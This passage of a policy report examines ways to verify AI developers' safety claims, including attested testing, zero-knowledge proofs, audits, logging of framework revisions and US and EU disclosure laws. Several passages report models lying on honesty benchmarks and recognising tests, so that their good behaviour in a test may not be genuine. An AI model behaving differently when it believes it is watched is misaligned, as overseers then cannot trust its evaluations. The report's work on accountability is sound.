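4. The software signs the score together with these hashes, and the company logs the signed record.

A reader checks the record by verifying that the processor's signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the software's hash matches a version the reader trusts, and that the random number is the one the tester sent. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes these checks for a public agency that uses AI to help score grant applications. The closest precedent Bicakci cites is a proposal for "attestable audits", in which testers run AI safety benchmarks inside such hardware and the model's weights can stay secret.

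With this arrangement, Heron Labs could not simply type a better number into its card. Readers could also see whether the company had tested the model it released. For example, xAI tested Grok Code Fast 1 for dangerous capabilities on a "near-release checkpoint", a version saved shortly before the final one, so an attested record would have contained a different hash from that of the released weights.

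Readers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of its design. Allen and colleagues also describe rollback attacks, in which the computer's operator interrupts the protected program and restores an earlier state, erasing everything that has happened since. Heron Labs could use one to repeat the test until it got a score it liked. Researchers have designed defences in which several machines jointly keep a counter that no single operator can reset, but these have their own drawbacks and are easy to get wrong.

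The hardware would not have caught Heron Labs' original mistake. If the grading software counts blank answers as refusals, the processor will help certify a score of 97%. Bicakci describes the same limit for grants, where attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision". An outsider could find the mistake by reading the grading software if the company published it.

### Proving a model's answers mathematically

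A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information that makes it true. For an AI model, let θ stand for the weights, x for the question, y for the answer and f for the model's calculation. The developer publishes commitments to θ and x, together with y and a proof that:

> y = f(θ, x) for the committed θ and x

Allen and colleagues explain that the verifier needs only the commitments, the answer and the proof. It never sees the weights and does not have to trust a chip manufacturer. If Heron Labs proved all 400 answers against the same commitment, it could not have used a more cautious model for the hardest requests.

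The main obstacle is the computation that proofs require. Allen and colleagues estimate that producing a proof takes "orders of magnitude" longer than running the model. In April 2026 Bicakci still considered proofs prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. zkLLM, one of the systems in the survey, was reported by its designers in 2024 to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes per answer, proving Heron Labs' test would take 100 hours for a model of that size, and leading models are probably far larger.

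The model used in the proof may also differ slightly from the one customers use. Most proof systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with simpler arithmetic, which can change some answers.

Statistical proofs take much less computation. The developer commits to the weights and to every intermediate value. The verifier picks one output value at random and follows a path back through the model's layers, asking the developer to reveal the values and weights along the way. If the developer secretly ran a different model, its intermediate values should differ enough for the check to detect it. The method adds only milliseconds, according to Allen and colleagues, but it does not yet fully protect against a developer who invents false intermediate values.

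### Releasing the model later

An outsider with the weights could run the test again, without any special hardware or proofs. Companies refuse to publish the weights of their leading models for commercial and safety reasons, but those reasons may weaken with age. Tang, who helped to set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center in 2023, builds on this in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, the LessWrong post mentioned earlier. The proposal has three steps:

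1. Each version of a model that a developer puts into service gets a hash as part of its name, and the developer runs it so that others can later reproduce its answers exactly.
2. The developer runs the tests for the system card inside attested hardware, which produces a permanent record with complete transcripts and hashes of the inputs.
3. The developer places an identical copy of the model in escrow, meaning that a third party holds it, and commits in advance to the conditions for its release.

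One possible condition for releasing the escrowed model is that public models have overtaken it on every risk that developers track. Anyone could then check the released model against its hash and the old transcripts. Tang suggests that before release, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the escrowed model had produced particular outputs.

The third step offers the strongest check on truth, because outsiders could try questions the developer never asked. A company that expected this in two years would have good reason to report its results honestly now. But the hospital that relied on Heron 2's card would have to wait two years for that check. Someone would also have to protect the weights from theft and decide when public models had caught up, and the developer would have an interest in delaying that decision.

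Reproducing old answers is hard because computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and different chips add in different orders. These small differences can occasionally change a word, and then the rest of the answer. Allen and colleagues describe remedies including one system that fixes the order of the calculations so that different chips give identical results, and another that accepts small differences within measured limits.

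### Accurate scores from poor tests

An attested test can still be a poor test. Suppose Heron Labs ran 100 MASK questions on each of two models in attested hardware. The first model has consistent beliefs on 90 questions and contradicts them on 54, so its dishonesty rate is 54%. The second has consistent beliefs on only 70 and contradicts them on 42, so its rate is 42%. Both models lie on 60% of the questions where they have consistent beliefs, but only the second would meet xAI's old limit, because it has consistent beliefs on fewer questions.

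The meaning of the scores is also in doubt. xAI suggested that Grok 4.20 may have scored better than Grok 4 because it follows instructions better, which is not the same as being more honest. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post from September 2025, objects more fundamentally that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk", the danger for which xAI had chosen it. The post's author reported a week later that xAI had not replied.

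A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In xAI's simulated misconduct scenarios, Grok 4.20 mentioned about 9% of the time that it might be in a test. xAI noted that the model could also have recognised a test without saying so. Attested hardware would accurately record a model's good behaviour in a test it had recognised.

### Auditors with access to confidential evidence

Judging the quality of a test takes an expert, often with access to material that the developer will not publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine the companies that build the most capable models. The auditors would see confidential evidence, such as a model's internals, records of how the company used its computers, and minutes of safety decisions, and could interview staff. They would check the company's claims and compare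 its conduct with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. Level 1 is the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for all developers of frontier models. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At that level, auditors use more confidential evidence, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

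An auditor with access to internal records could have helped in both disputes above. It could have checked whether xAI had invoked its exception before releasing Grok Code Fast 1, and when OpenAI had settled on its reading of the safeguard. An internal memo written before the release would have supported either company's account.

Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions stop being true, because a change to the model can make an audit misleading within days. Auditors could log their findings, and log a withdrawal when a finding lapsed. A customer who checked the log would then see that an audit no longer covered the current model, even if the company still displayed the audit on its website.

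A company that pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, so Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. (Adler, one of OpenAI's critics over GPT-5.3-Codex, co-wrote the paper.) Gallagher adds that an audit is of little use if the standard is weak. Gallagher thinks Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its Frontier Compliance Framework because the company wrote the framework to be easy to satisfy.

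### Regular reports on model behaviour

Audits are occasional, but many promises concern a model's everyday behavior. OpenAI and Anthropic have published specifications, or specs, that describe how their models should behave; Anthropic's is Claude's constitution. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan proposes that developers regularly report how well their models follow these specs.

For each behaviour in the spec, the system card would contain a test result or the reason there was none. Further reports would cover the model's behaviour after release, any serious violations and what the company did about them. Chan gives GPT-5.3-Codex as an example of current gaps. In its card, OpenAI discussed how it keeps the model from destroying data, but did not clearly test whether the model stops to ask for approval when it should, which is part of staying within its agreed autonomy.

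Chan also wants companies to describe how they make a model follow its spec. In July 2025, xAI's Grok made frequent antisemitic comments after an unauthorised change to its system prompt. The framework xAI published the following month described no measures to prevent such changes.

A log would make these reports easier to interpret if each report included the hash of the spec it was based on. Suppose Heron 2 followed its spec 95% of the time in spring and 98% in autumn. The model might have improved, or the company might have removed a difficult rule. With the hashes and copies of both specs, a reader could check whether the rules had changed.

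The percentages would still come from the company, which could make mistakes or misrepresent them. Chan also doubts that the difference between 95% and 98% would always mean much. Regular reporting could make specs worse, because a developer that has to publish its failures may make its rules vaguer or leave out the ones that are hardest for its models to follow. Readers could use a log to find a rule that the company had deleted, but not one that it had decided never to publish.

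## Legal duties to publish changes and keep old versions

When Meta deleted "match or" from the scope of its framework in March 2025 and kept the version number, no AI law required it to disclose the change. California now has a law on revising such documents, New York has one that takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has a code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Illinois has also passed a law on safety frameworks, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Whether these rules would expose the same edit today depends on whether developers must keep old versions public, whether they must list every change, whether the duty covers system cards as well as frameworks, and who checks compliance.

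### California's SB 53

Senate Bill 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its duties on frameworks apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model, or begun training one, using more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

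The law does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out. The deadline also allows a company to work under a changed framework for up to a month before the public sees it. The law does not require the company to keep the old version online, list its changes or use a new version number. The only text the company must retain is what it redacted from the documents it published, which it must keep for five years.

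SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments before or when it releases a model, and the developer can do so in a system card. It has to report again when it releases a "substantially modified version" of the model, but the law has no rule about later edits to the card. Anthropic's changelogs for its cards therefore go beyond what the law requires.

The law also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, how the company manages it, and whether a large developer is complying with its framework. Catastrophic risk here means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological weapon attack. The ban would cover the incorrect refusal rate from the fictional Heron Labs only if the test concerned dangers on that scale.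 Even then, the company could rely on an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A changelog that described a weakened threshold as "minor edits" might be misleading under the law, but a court would have to decide.

A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so they might not cover someone in the communications department who saw that "match or" had been deleted.

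Supporters of the law see it as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and public bodies verify their claims. It also concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The revision rules in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copy California's almost word for word, including the undefined term "material modification", the required justification and the 30-day deadline. The rules on system cards, false statements and redacted text also match. New York requires frameworks to describe the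 company's practices "in detail", a phrase missing from California's text.

The larger differences are in enforcement. The penalty rises to up to $3 million for repeat violations. Only the Attorney General can seek it, and private citizens cannot sue. The law also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade.

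Two New York State Senate bills would tighten checks on developers' frameworks. One would require each large developer to hire an outside verifier every year to report on whether the developer had complied with its framework and where the framework was too unclear to assess. The other, *An Act to amend the general business law*, would have the new office set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. A verifier who checks once a year could easily miss an edit to the framework unless someone had kept the earlier text.

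### The European Union's Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories have to assess their framework at least every twelve months, include with each update a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, and give the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, as Zhu summarises. Each changelog also needs a version number and the date of the change.

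Under the Code, signatories write a Model Report, the European counterpart of a system card, for the AI Office on each model that poses systemic risk. Updates to the report also need a changelog. Signatories must keep previous versions of separate technical documentation until ten years after the model's release. These records help the regulator, but the public may see only summaries of the framework and the Model Report, and the Code does not require companies to keep old summaries online.

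The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. It can request documents and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is therefore the only one of these regulators that both routinely receives the revised text and can punish a breach.

| | SB 53 | EU Code | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | Yes, for signatories | No, from 1 January 2027 |
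| Must the old version stay public? | No | No | No |
| Must the developer list every change? | No, only justify a material modification | Not clearly: it must explain how and why the text changed | No, only justify a material modification |
| Does the duty cover edits to system cards? | No | Yes, for Model Reports sent to the AI Office | No |
| Who checks? | The Attorney General | The AI Office | The Attorney General and a new state office |

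### Whether federal law could override the states

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or takes priority over it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine warned that the California and New York laws could both face such challenges. In June 2026 two members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

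Both state laws were still on the books in early December 2026. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase a state's AI laws, and it has contested each federal attempt (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the change in Congress, though they think the change could lead to a federal standard (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). A federal standard that copied SB 53's wording would have the same gaps.

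### The "match or" edit under each set of rules

A large developer that made Meta's edit in California today would first have to decide whether deleting two words was a material modification. Zhu counted the deletion as material, but Zhu judges each commitment separately, while the law refers to a modification of the whole framework. If the developer decided the edit was immaterial, it would publish no justification, and the Attorney General would have no notice that there was anything to dispute.

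If the company decided the edit was material, it could post the new file with a sentence about "focusing our framework on the models that matter most". That would probably meet the duty to publish changes, and the company could remove the old file the same day. However, SB 53 requires the framework to apply to all the developer's frontier models, which the law defines by computing power. If the edit excluded a model above the computing threshold because that model only matched its rivals, the framework itself might break the law.

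The New York rules would lead to the same result from January. Under the EU Code, the company would owe the AI Office the new file within five business days and a changelog with a date, so reusing the version number would conceal less. An official with both files could find the deletion in seconds by running a comparison program. Members of the public could not do so if they had only the summaries. (Meta itself declined to sign the Code in 2025.)

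### Justification, enumeration and log

These rules mostly require a justification, which explains why a framework changed. An enumeration lists what changed, item by item. A log records that the document changed, and when. For Meta's edit, the three might look like this:

A justification, an enumeration and a log entry record different things about the same change to a safety framework. The justification gives the developer's reason, such as "We narrowed our scope to concentrate on models that could create new risks." The enumeration lists the edit and its effect. Here, the developer deleted "match or" from the scope, which weakened the framework because it no longer covers models that only equal the most capable systems. The log entry records that Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (hash 8f88ef3...) was added on 28 March 2025 and replaces the version with hash 9fa301d...

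The first two entries are invented, but the hashes are the first characters of those Zhu recorded for Meta's two files. Each entry could be accurate even if the others were missing. The justification alone would give the company's reasons but not which models had dropped out, and the log entry alone would show that the file had changed but not how.

Zhu argues that lawmakers chose the wrong one of the three. A company can satisfy a duty to justify a change, or to say "how" a framework changed, with a line about a whole class of commitments. Such lines accounted for about a third of the material changes in Zhu's count. Zhu therefore proposes an enumeration duty, under which the developer would list each material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers could check against the text. This would especially help auditors, because an auditor who works only from the current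 framework accepts every unannounced weakening as the new baseline.

Zhu also looked for signs that the justification duty had helped. Companies' accounts failed to fully identify 60% of material changes (92 of 153) in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect, and 67% (160 of 239) in the five afterwards. One of the later five came from Naver, a South Korean company that may fall outside the law, but leaving it out still gives 67% (143 of 215). Zhu acknowledges that eight revisions cannot show what the law caused.

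The law may also not cover the documents in this comparison. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, so the 30-day duty may not apply to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Zhu compared. In the compliance framework, Anthropic goes beyond the law by promising a changelog as well as a justification. But Anthropic withdrew the framework's three earlier versions, which SB 53 does not forbid.

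The AI Office might not need new legislation to get better accounts of changes. It could interpret a duty to explain "how" a framework changed as requiring the changelog to identify each altered commitment. New York's office could try to do the same through its rules.

### What a redline adds and what it can hide

The best evidence for enumeration is the small revision of Anthropic's policy from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026. Zhu traced 61 commitments and found that Anthropic kept 56 without a material change, weakened four and added one. Anthropic published an entry in its version history, a changelog inside the document and a redline to describe the revision.

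The first two accounts left two of the five changes unclear. One change concerned how Anthropic uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports, and the changelog mentioned it without indicating the direction of the change. The other altered the comparison that determines when a model used only inside the company needs a Risk Report, and neither account mentioned it. The redline showed both because it included every change.

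But Anthropic did not publish the direction of those two changes. Readers had to compare the old and new wording in the redline to work out whether the rule had become stricter. Zhu writes that a redline "satisfies the duty mechanically", which seems too generous because the proposed duty includes stating the direction.

That revision's redline had only fifteen marked passages, nine of which mattered, so an attentive reader could get through it in a few minutes. Zhu warns that a company could meet the duty only in form, by marking every edit without flagging the material ones. Suppose it reworded 250 sentences and also deleted "match or". A reader who had time for 25 of the 251 marks, picked at random, would have about a 10% chance of seeing the deletion. This could happen unintentionally, since a new house style for spelling could produce most of the marks.

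Redlines also become less useful as revisions get larger. If a company reorganises its whole framework, nearly every line is marked as changed, and a sentence that has moved ten pages appears as a deletion and an unrelated addition. Anthropic published redlines for five of its eight revisions to the Responsible Scaling Policy, but not for the largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0.

A better rule would require a full redline and a list of material changes. Readers could use the list to decide where to look, and check it against the redline if they doubted it. Companies would still dispute what counted as material, so the rule would need a definition. Zhu's six tests are a plausible start, because other coders who applied them mostly agreed with Zhu about which changes were material. The list could be long (Meta's 2026 revision would have needed 81 entries), but the company would know its own edits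 better than anyone else.

### Combining a log with an enumeration duty

Readers can check a list of changes only if they have the old text. If a company deleted the old file, it could leave a change off the list and the list would still look complete. If a log held the old file's hash and a library held a copy, any reader could compare the two versions independently. The log would also expose revisions published without a list, such as a file replaced under the same version number.

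The dates would help people check whether a company met its legal deadlines. Suppose an archived copy of a company's website showed new wording on 1 June, and the company logged its justification on 20 July. If the change was material, the company would have missed California's 30-day deadline. However, the log could not show when managers had adopted the change internally, so a company that kept the new wording to itself for months could still appear to be on time.

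California's rule on redacted text has a similar weakness. If the Attorney General asked in 2030 for a passage that a company had redacted in 2026, nobody outside the company could tell whether the text it supplied was the original. A salted commitment to the passage, logged on the day of publication, would let the Attorney General check that text without revealing the passage to the public in the meantime.

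If the company attached a list of material changes to the new entry, a hospital or reporter could read the list first and leave the full comparison of the two versions to a monitor. If the monitor found an omission, the company would have signed an incomplete list, and a prosecutor could ask whether it was a misleading statement.

### What EDGAR shows about amended filings

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has run EDGAR, a public database of corporate disclosures, since the 1990s. Companies with publicly traded shares file their annual reports and other documents there, and each filing gets a number and a record of when the SEC accepted it. To correct an annual report, or Form 10-K, a company files a Form 10-K/A. This amendment must contain the complete text of every item it changes and new certifications from the chief executive and chief financial officer. The original filing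 stays in the database.

If frameworks worked this way, Meta would have had to file its new scope section as an amendment, and the old version, with the words "match or", would still be listed next to it. The rules for some securities filings come even closer to requiring a list of changes. When a company amends the registration statement it files before selling new shares, it must mark the paragraphs it changed.

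A 2002 law requires the SEC to review each listed company's EDGAR filings at least once every three years, so companies can expect someone to read them. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an official to read a revised framework.

Even so, companies can make corrections hard to notice. If old accounts contain a serious error, the company has to announce within four business days that investors should no longer rely on them. Accounting researchers use the term "stealth restatement" for a correction that a company makes in its next regular report without such an announcement or an amended filing. The old and new figures are both on record, but investors have to compare them to find the correction.

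A filing's presence on EDGAR does not prove that it is true. In May 2015 somebody used EDGAR to file a fake takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon from a firm that did not exist, and Avon's shares briefly jumped by about 20%. The SEC can also remove a filing in rare cases, for example to protect personal information. Because EDGAR has no public hash tree, readers have to trust the SEC not to abuse that power.

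### Regulators as log operators

The EU's AI Office already receives the frameworks that a log would need. Zhu points out that the office could calculate the share of silent changes for every signatory under the current rules. It could also publish each framework's hash and date without revealing confidential passages. If a company published only a summary, the summary would have a different hash, so the log entry would need both hashes and a statement that one document summarised the other.

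New York's office could become a log operator. The RAISE Act allows it to "consider" further publication requirements, including "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office", but whether this power extends to a public log is untested. The office must publish a list of the large developers that have filed a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts, and it can charge those developers for its running costs. A monitor could compare that list with the log to find developers that had entered nothing, but could not use it to find a document missing from a developer that had entered others.

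California has less existing law to build a log on. Its Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of risks from models that companies use internally, but those summaries are confidential, and SB 53 does not require companies to send the office their frameworks, so a log there would probably need a new law. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the Attorney General and a state senator have proposed another AI bill, but it aims to slow AI development and manage its risks.

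The main advantage of having a regulator run the log is that it can fine companies that submit nothing. It would still need outside witnesses, because a new administration might want to remove an embarrassing entry, or a company might persuade an official to remove one. Congress could also preempt the law under which a state ran its log. The state office might then stop accepting entries, but anyone who had kept the log's last tree head and copies of the documents could still prove what the old frameworks contained.

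## Why developers would or would not join, and who could require it

No law in force requires AI developers to enter their safety documents in a public log, so participation is voluntary. Certificate authorities, the companies that issue website certificates, had the same choice when the first certificate logs opened in 2013. Most did not log their certificates until Google's Chrome browser began to penalise unlogged ones.

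### How certificate logging spread

In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and created false certificates, including one for Google's domains. *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* (Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, 2019) recounts that attackers used the Google certificate against internet users in Iran. Browsers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, but they still accepted every other authority's certificates for any website. Website owners had no way to learn that a stranger had obtained a certificate for their site, so Google's engineers designed public logs where owners could find out.

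At first, certificate authorities had little reason to use the logs. Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues (2018) found in *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* that the early entries were mainly certificates from Google and GoDaddy. Other authorities worried about privacy and business secrets, and gained nothing by joining because browsers treated logged and unlogged certificates alike. Google changed that in three stages, according to *Certificate Transparency*, its guide for website operators and programmers.

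| Start | Certificates covered | What Chrome did if a certificate was unlogged |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Extended Validation certificates, which need extra identity checks | Stopped showing the owner's legal name in the address bar |
| June 2016 | New certificates from Symantec | Rejected the certificate |
| After 30 April 2018 | All new certificates | Blocked the connection and showed a warning |

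Google announced the first stage of its Certificate Transparency requirement in September 2013, but Stark and colleagues found that most certificate authorities waited until the month before the deadline to comply.

The second stage followed a discovery in the logs. In September 2015 Google found a certificate for google.com that it had never requested, issued by Symantec, a large authority. According to EFF, a digital rights group, this was the first time the logs had exposed a certificate of that kind. Symantec investigated and reported 23 test certificates affecting five organisations. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, wrote that Google then found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work". Symantec investigated again and found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered.

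Google ordered Symantec to log all its new certificates, explain why it had missed so many and undergo an outside security audit. In March 2017 Google proposed to gradually stop accepting Symantec's existing certificates, eWEEK reported. Symantec called Google's claims "exaggerated and misleading" in a statement reproduced by CircleID (2017). Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert later that year.

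Google planned to start the third stage in October 2017, and authorities did not hurry. In April 2017, *Certificate Transparency in Chrome* (Sleevi, 2017) announced a delay to give other browsers better support. Authorities took the new deadline seriously. The five largest, which issued 99% of certificates, sharply increased their logging, and the final jumps began in March 2018. By early September, 99.5% of the connections for which Chrome required a logged certificate had one.

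Chrome made unlogged certificates nearly useless, which hash trees cannot do. *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs, points out that a dishonest authority cannot defeat the system by keeping a certificate out of the logs, because browsers will not accept it. By contrast, an AI model works equally well whether or not its system card is in a log.

Stark and colleagues also credit the small number of authorities, which could do the work for millions of websites. By contrast, few websites adopted an earlier security measure that each owner had to set up separately. There are even fewer leading AI developers, which should make logging easier to organise.

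But gatekeepers risk having their warnings ignored and losing users. In September 2018, 49% of the people who saw Chrome's warning about an unlogged certificate continued to the website anyway. During an earlier fault that produced false warnings, some people switched browsers. Google could withstand the loss of a few users, but a smaller gatekeeper might have dropped the requirement.

Some companies logged certificates voluntarily. Cloudflare logged every certificate it served, mostly before any browser required it, and in early 2018 it accounted for 42% of the compliant websites among the 10,000 most popular.

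### Who could act as gatekeeper for AI documents

A large customer could refuse to buy a model unless its system card was in a log. One hospital has little bargaining power with OpenAI, but a government has more. US agencies already use a programme called FedRAMP to check the security of commercial cloud services, and a similar programme could require a log receipt for each model's system card.

Such a rule would bind only companies that wanted the contract. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety. Logging a PDF is a much smaller demand, so few companies would refuse a contract over it. The rule would be more likely to fail because an agency waived it for a model it badly wanted.

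Regulators could impose the strictest requirement. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. A regulator with similar powers could make a log receipt a condition of release, which would be very close to Chrome's rule. The state laws in California and New York instead let a company release a model first and pay a fine later. Gallagher compares California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation with Anthropic's reported revenue of nearly $20 billion a year, which is about $1 million every 26 minutes.

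SpaceX (the owner of xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed on AI safety deadlines with the White House, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report from 4 December 2026 in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It must also announce a plan for controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

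An auditor could refuse to give a clean report on any policy that was not in a log. However, Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the commitments covers old versions of documents. The companies could still log their minimum standards on the day of the January deadline, so that auditors could later judge the companies against the original text.

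Insurers also need to know what a company claimed about its safeguards when it bought cover, because a false statement can be grounds for refusing to pay. They could offer a discount to companies that log their documents. The biggest developers may be able to bear most of their own losses, so insurers would probably have more influence over smaller companies that build products on other developers' models.

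Cloud platforms are the closest technical match for a browser. Many businesses use models through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, whose software could check for a log receipt before listing a model. Microsoft already publishes some safety results in its catalogue. But OpenAI and Anthropic also sell directly to customers, and the platforms have a commercial interest in the models they would check. Google makes its own models, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested heavily in other developers.

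Google also had several roles in the certificate business, but it had a strong motive to enforce logging because attackers could use false certificates to impersonate its websites. A cloud company suffers no comparable harm when a developer edits a system card without announcing the change.

The most plausible starting point is therefore a government purchasing rule, perhaps enforced by the cloud platforms that supply the agencies. The government could follow Chrome's staged approach, first marking which models have logged cards and later refusing models without them.

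### What a developer would gain and lose

Until somebody requires logging, a developer will join only if it expects to benefit. One benefit is protection against false accusations. Suppose a hospital claims that Heron Labs, a fictional developer, added a warning about drug doses to its system card only after a patient was harmed. If the log has an entry from before the patient was harmed and a library has the matching file, Heron Labs can show that the warning was already there.

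The log would be less useful if somebody falsely claimed that Heron Labs had made a promise. The company could point out that the log contained no such promise, but its accuser could reply that the company had published the promise without logging it.

A log could also make a company's self-assessments more believable. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic introduced a roadmap of "nonbinding but publicly-declared" safety goals and committed to grading its own progress openly. A company that sets and grades its own goals could make one easier just before grading it. If Anthropic logged each roadmap on publication, buyers and critics could check the grades against the original goals. A competitor without a log would have to ask people to trust its account of what its goals had been.

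The work itself would be cheap, but joining would have other costs.

Signed, dated documents are convenient evidence for people who sue. The Future of Life Institute mentions the lawsuit by Adam Raine's family, which alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. In such a dispute, a full history of the relevant documents could help whichever side was right. A cautious lawyer might still advise a developer against creating one, because the developer can't know in advance whether it would help or hurt its case.

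A log can also reveal things a company wants to keep private. When Scheitle and colleagues set up decoy websites whose names appeared only in certificate logs, outsiders began scanning them within minutes. Symantec ran a log that hid parts of website names, but Google refused to let Chrome accept certificates with hidden names, because attackers could hide names the same way. An AI log could similarly reveal an unreleased model's name. A salted commitment would hide the contents of an entry but not its timing, so competitors might guess that a burst of new entries meant a launch was near.

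Honest corrections could be embarrassing too. A developer that logged twenty small mistakes might look less competent than one that never checked its work. A developer that joined alone would also give critics an orderly record of every promise it had weakened, while those critics would have to search web archives for its competitors' changes. This disadvantage would shrink if several companies joined together, as the six companies have just done with auditors.

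In its 2025 proposal for a transparency law, Anthropic argued that a legal duty to disclose would prevent companies from withdrawing voluntary disclosures as their models became more powerful. It also called for exemptions for smaller developers and a right to redact sensitive information, both of which a logging rule could include.

### Whether permanent records would discourage promises

Companies may avoid making some statements if they know they can never erase them. In a LessWrong discussion about setting up a watchdog for AI companies, someone who already tracked their safety practices warned that a "wall of shame" discourages "nontrivial, falsifiable" commitments. The wall would include a company that made ten serious promises and broke two, but not a company that promised nothing, even though the second is probably worse.

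Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the idea of responsible scaling policies and led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, gives some direct evidence for this worry. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says he always expected Anthropic to revise its first policy. He would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" policy at the start if he had known that many people would see weaker commitments as dishonourable.

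Anthropic's response to California's SB 53 fits the same pattern. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher calls it "significantly thinner" than the Responsible Scaling Policy, because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The more detailed commitments remained in the voluntary policy. This suggests that Anthropic writes more cautiously when breaking a promise could lead to a fine. It is weaker evidence about logs, because logs impose no fines and Anthropic kept publishing the detailed policy even though anyone could save a copy.

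Strict promises can also distort test results. Under its old policy, Anthropic would have had to adopt very demanding safeguards or slow down once a model crossed certain thresholds. Karnofsky, quoted by Gallagher, wrote that this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also lists this incentive among the reasons for the policy change. Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under the pressure. But a company that could no longer quietly soften a threshold might be more tempted to report that its model had not reached it. A log would preserve that report without showing that it was wrong.

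These are serious concerns, but logs would add little to the pressure companies already face over well-known promises. Reporters, bloggers and web archives already track those, so a company afraid of being quoted has reason to be cautious now. Logs would add pressure mainly over obscure passages and short-lived pages.

Karnofsky's account also supports keeping lasting records, because a company that can quietly lower its published standard can avoid the embarrassment of missing it without doing the work. One of his original hopes was that companies would work hard to avoid that embarrassment, and he believes this partly succeeded. He thinks Anthropic's safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons would have been easier to get around without something like the policy.

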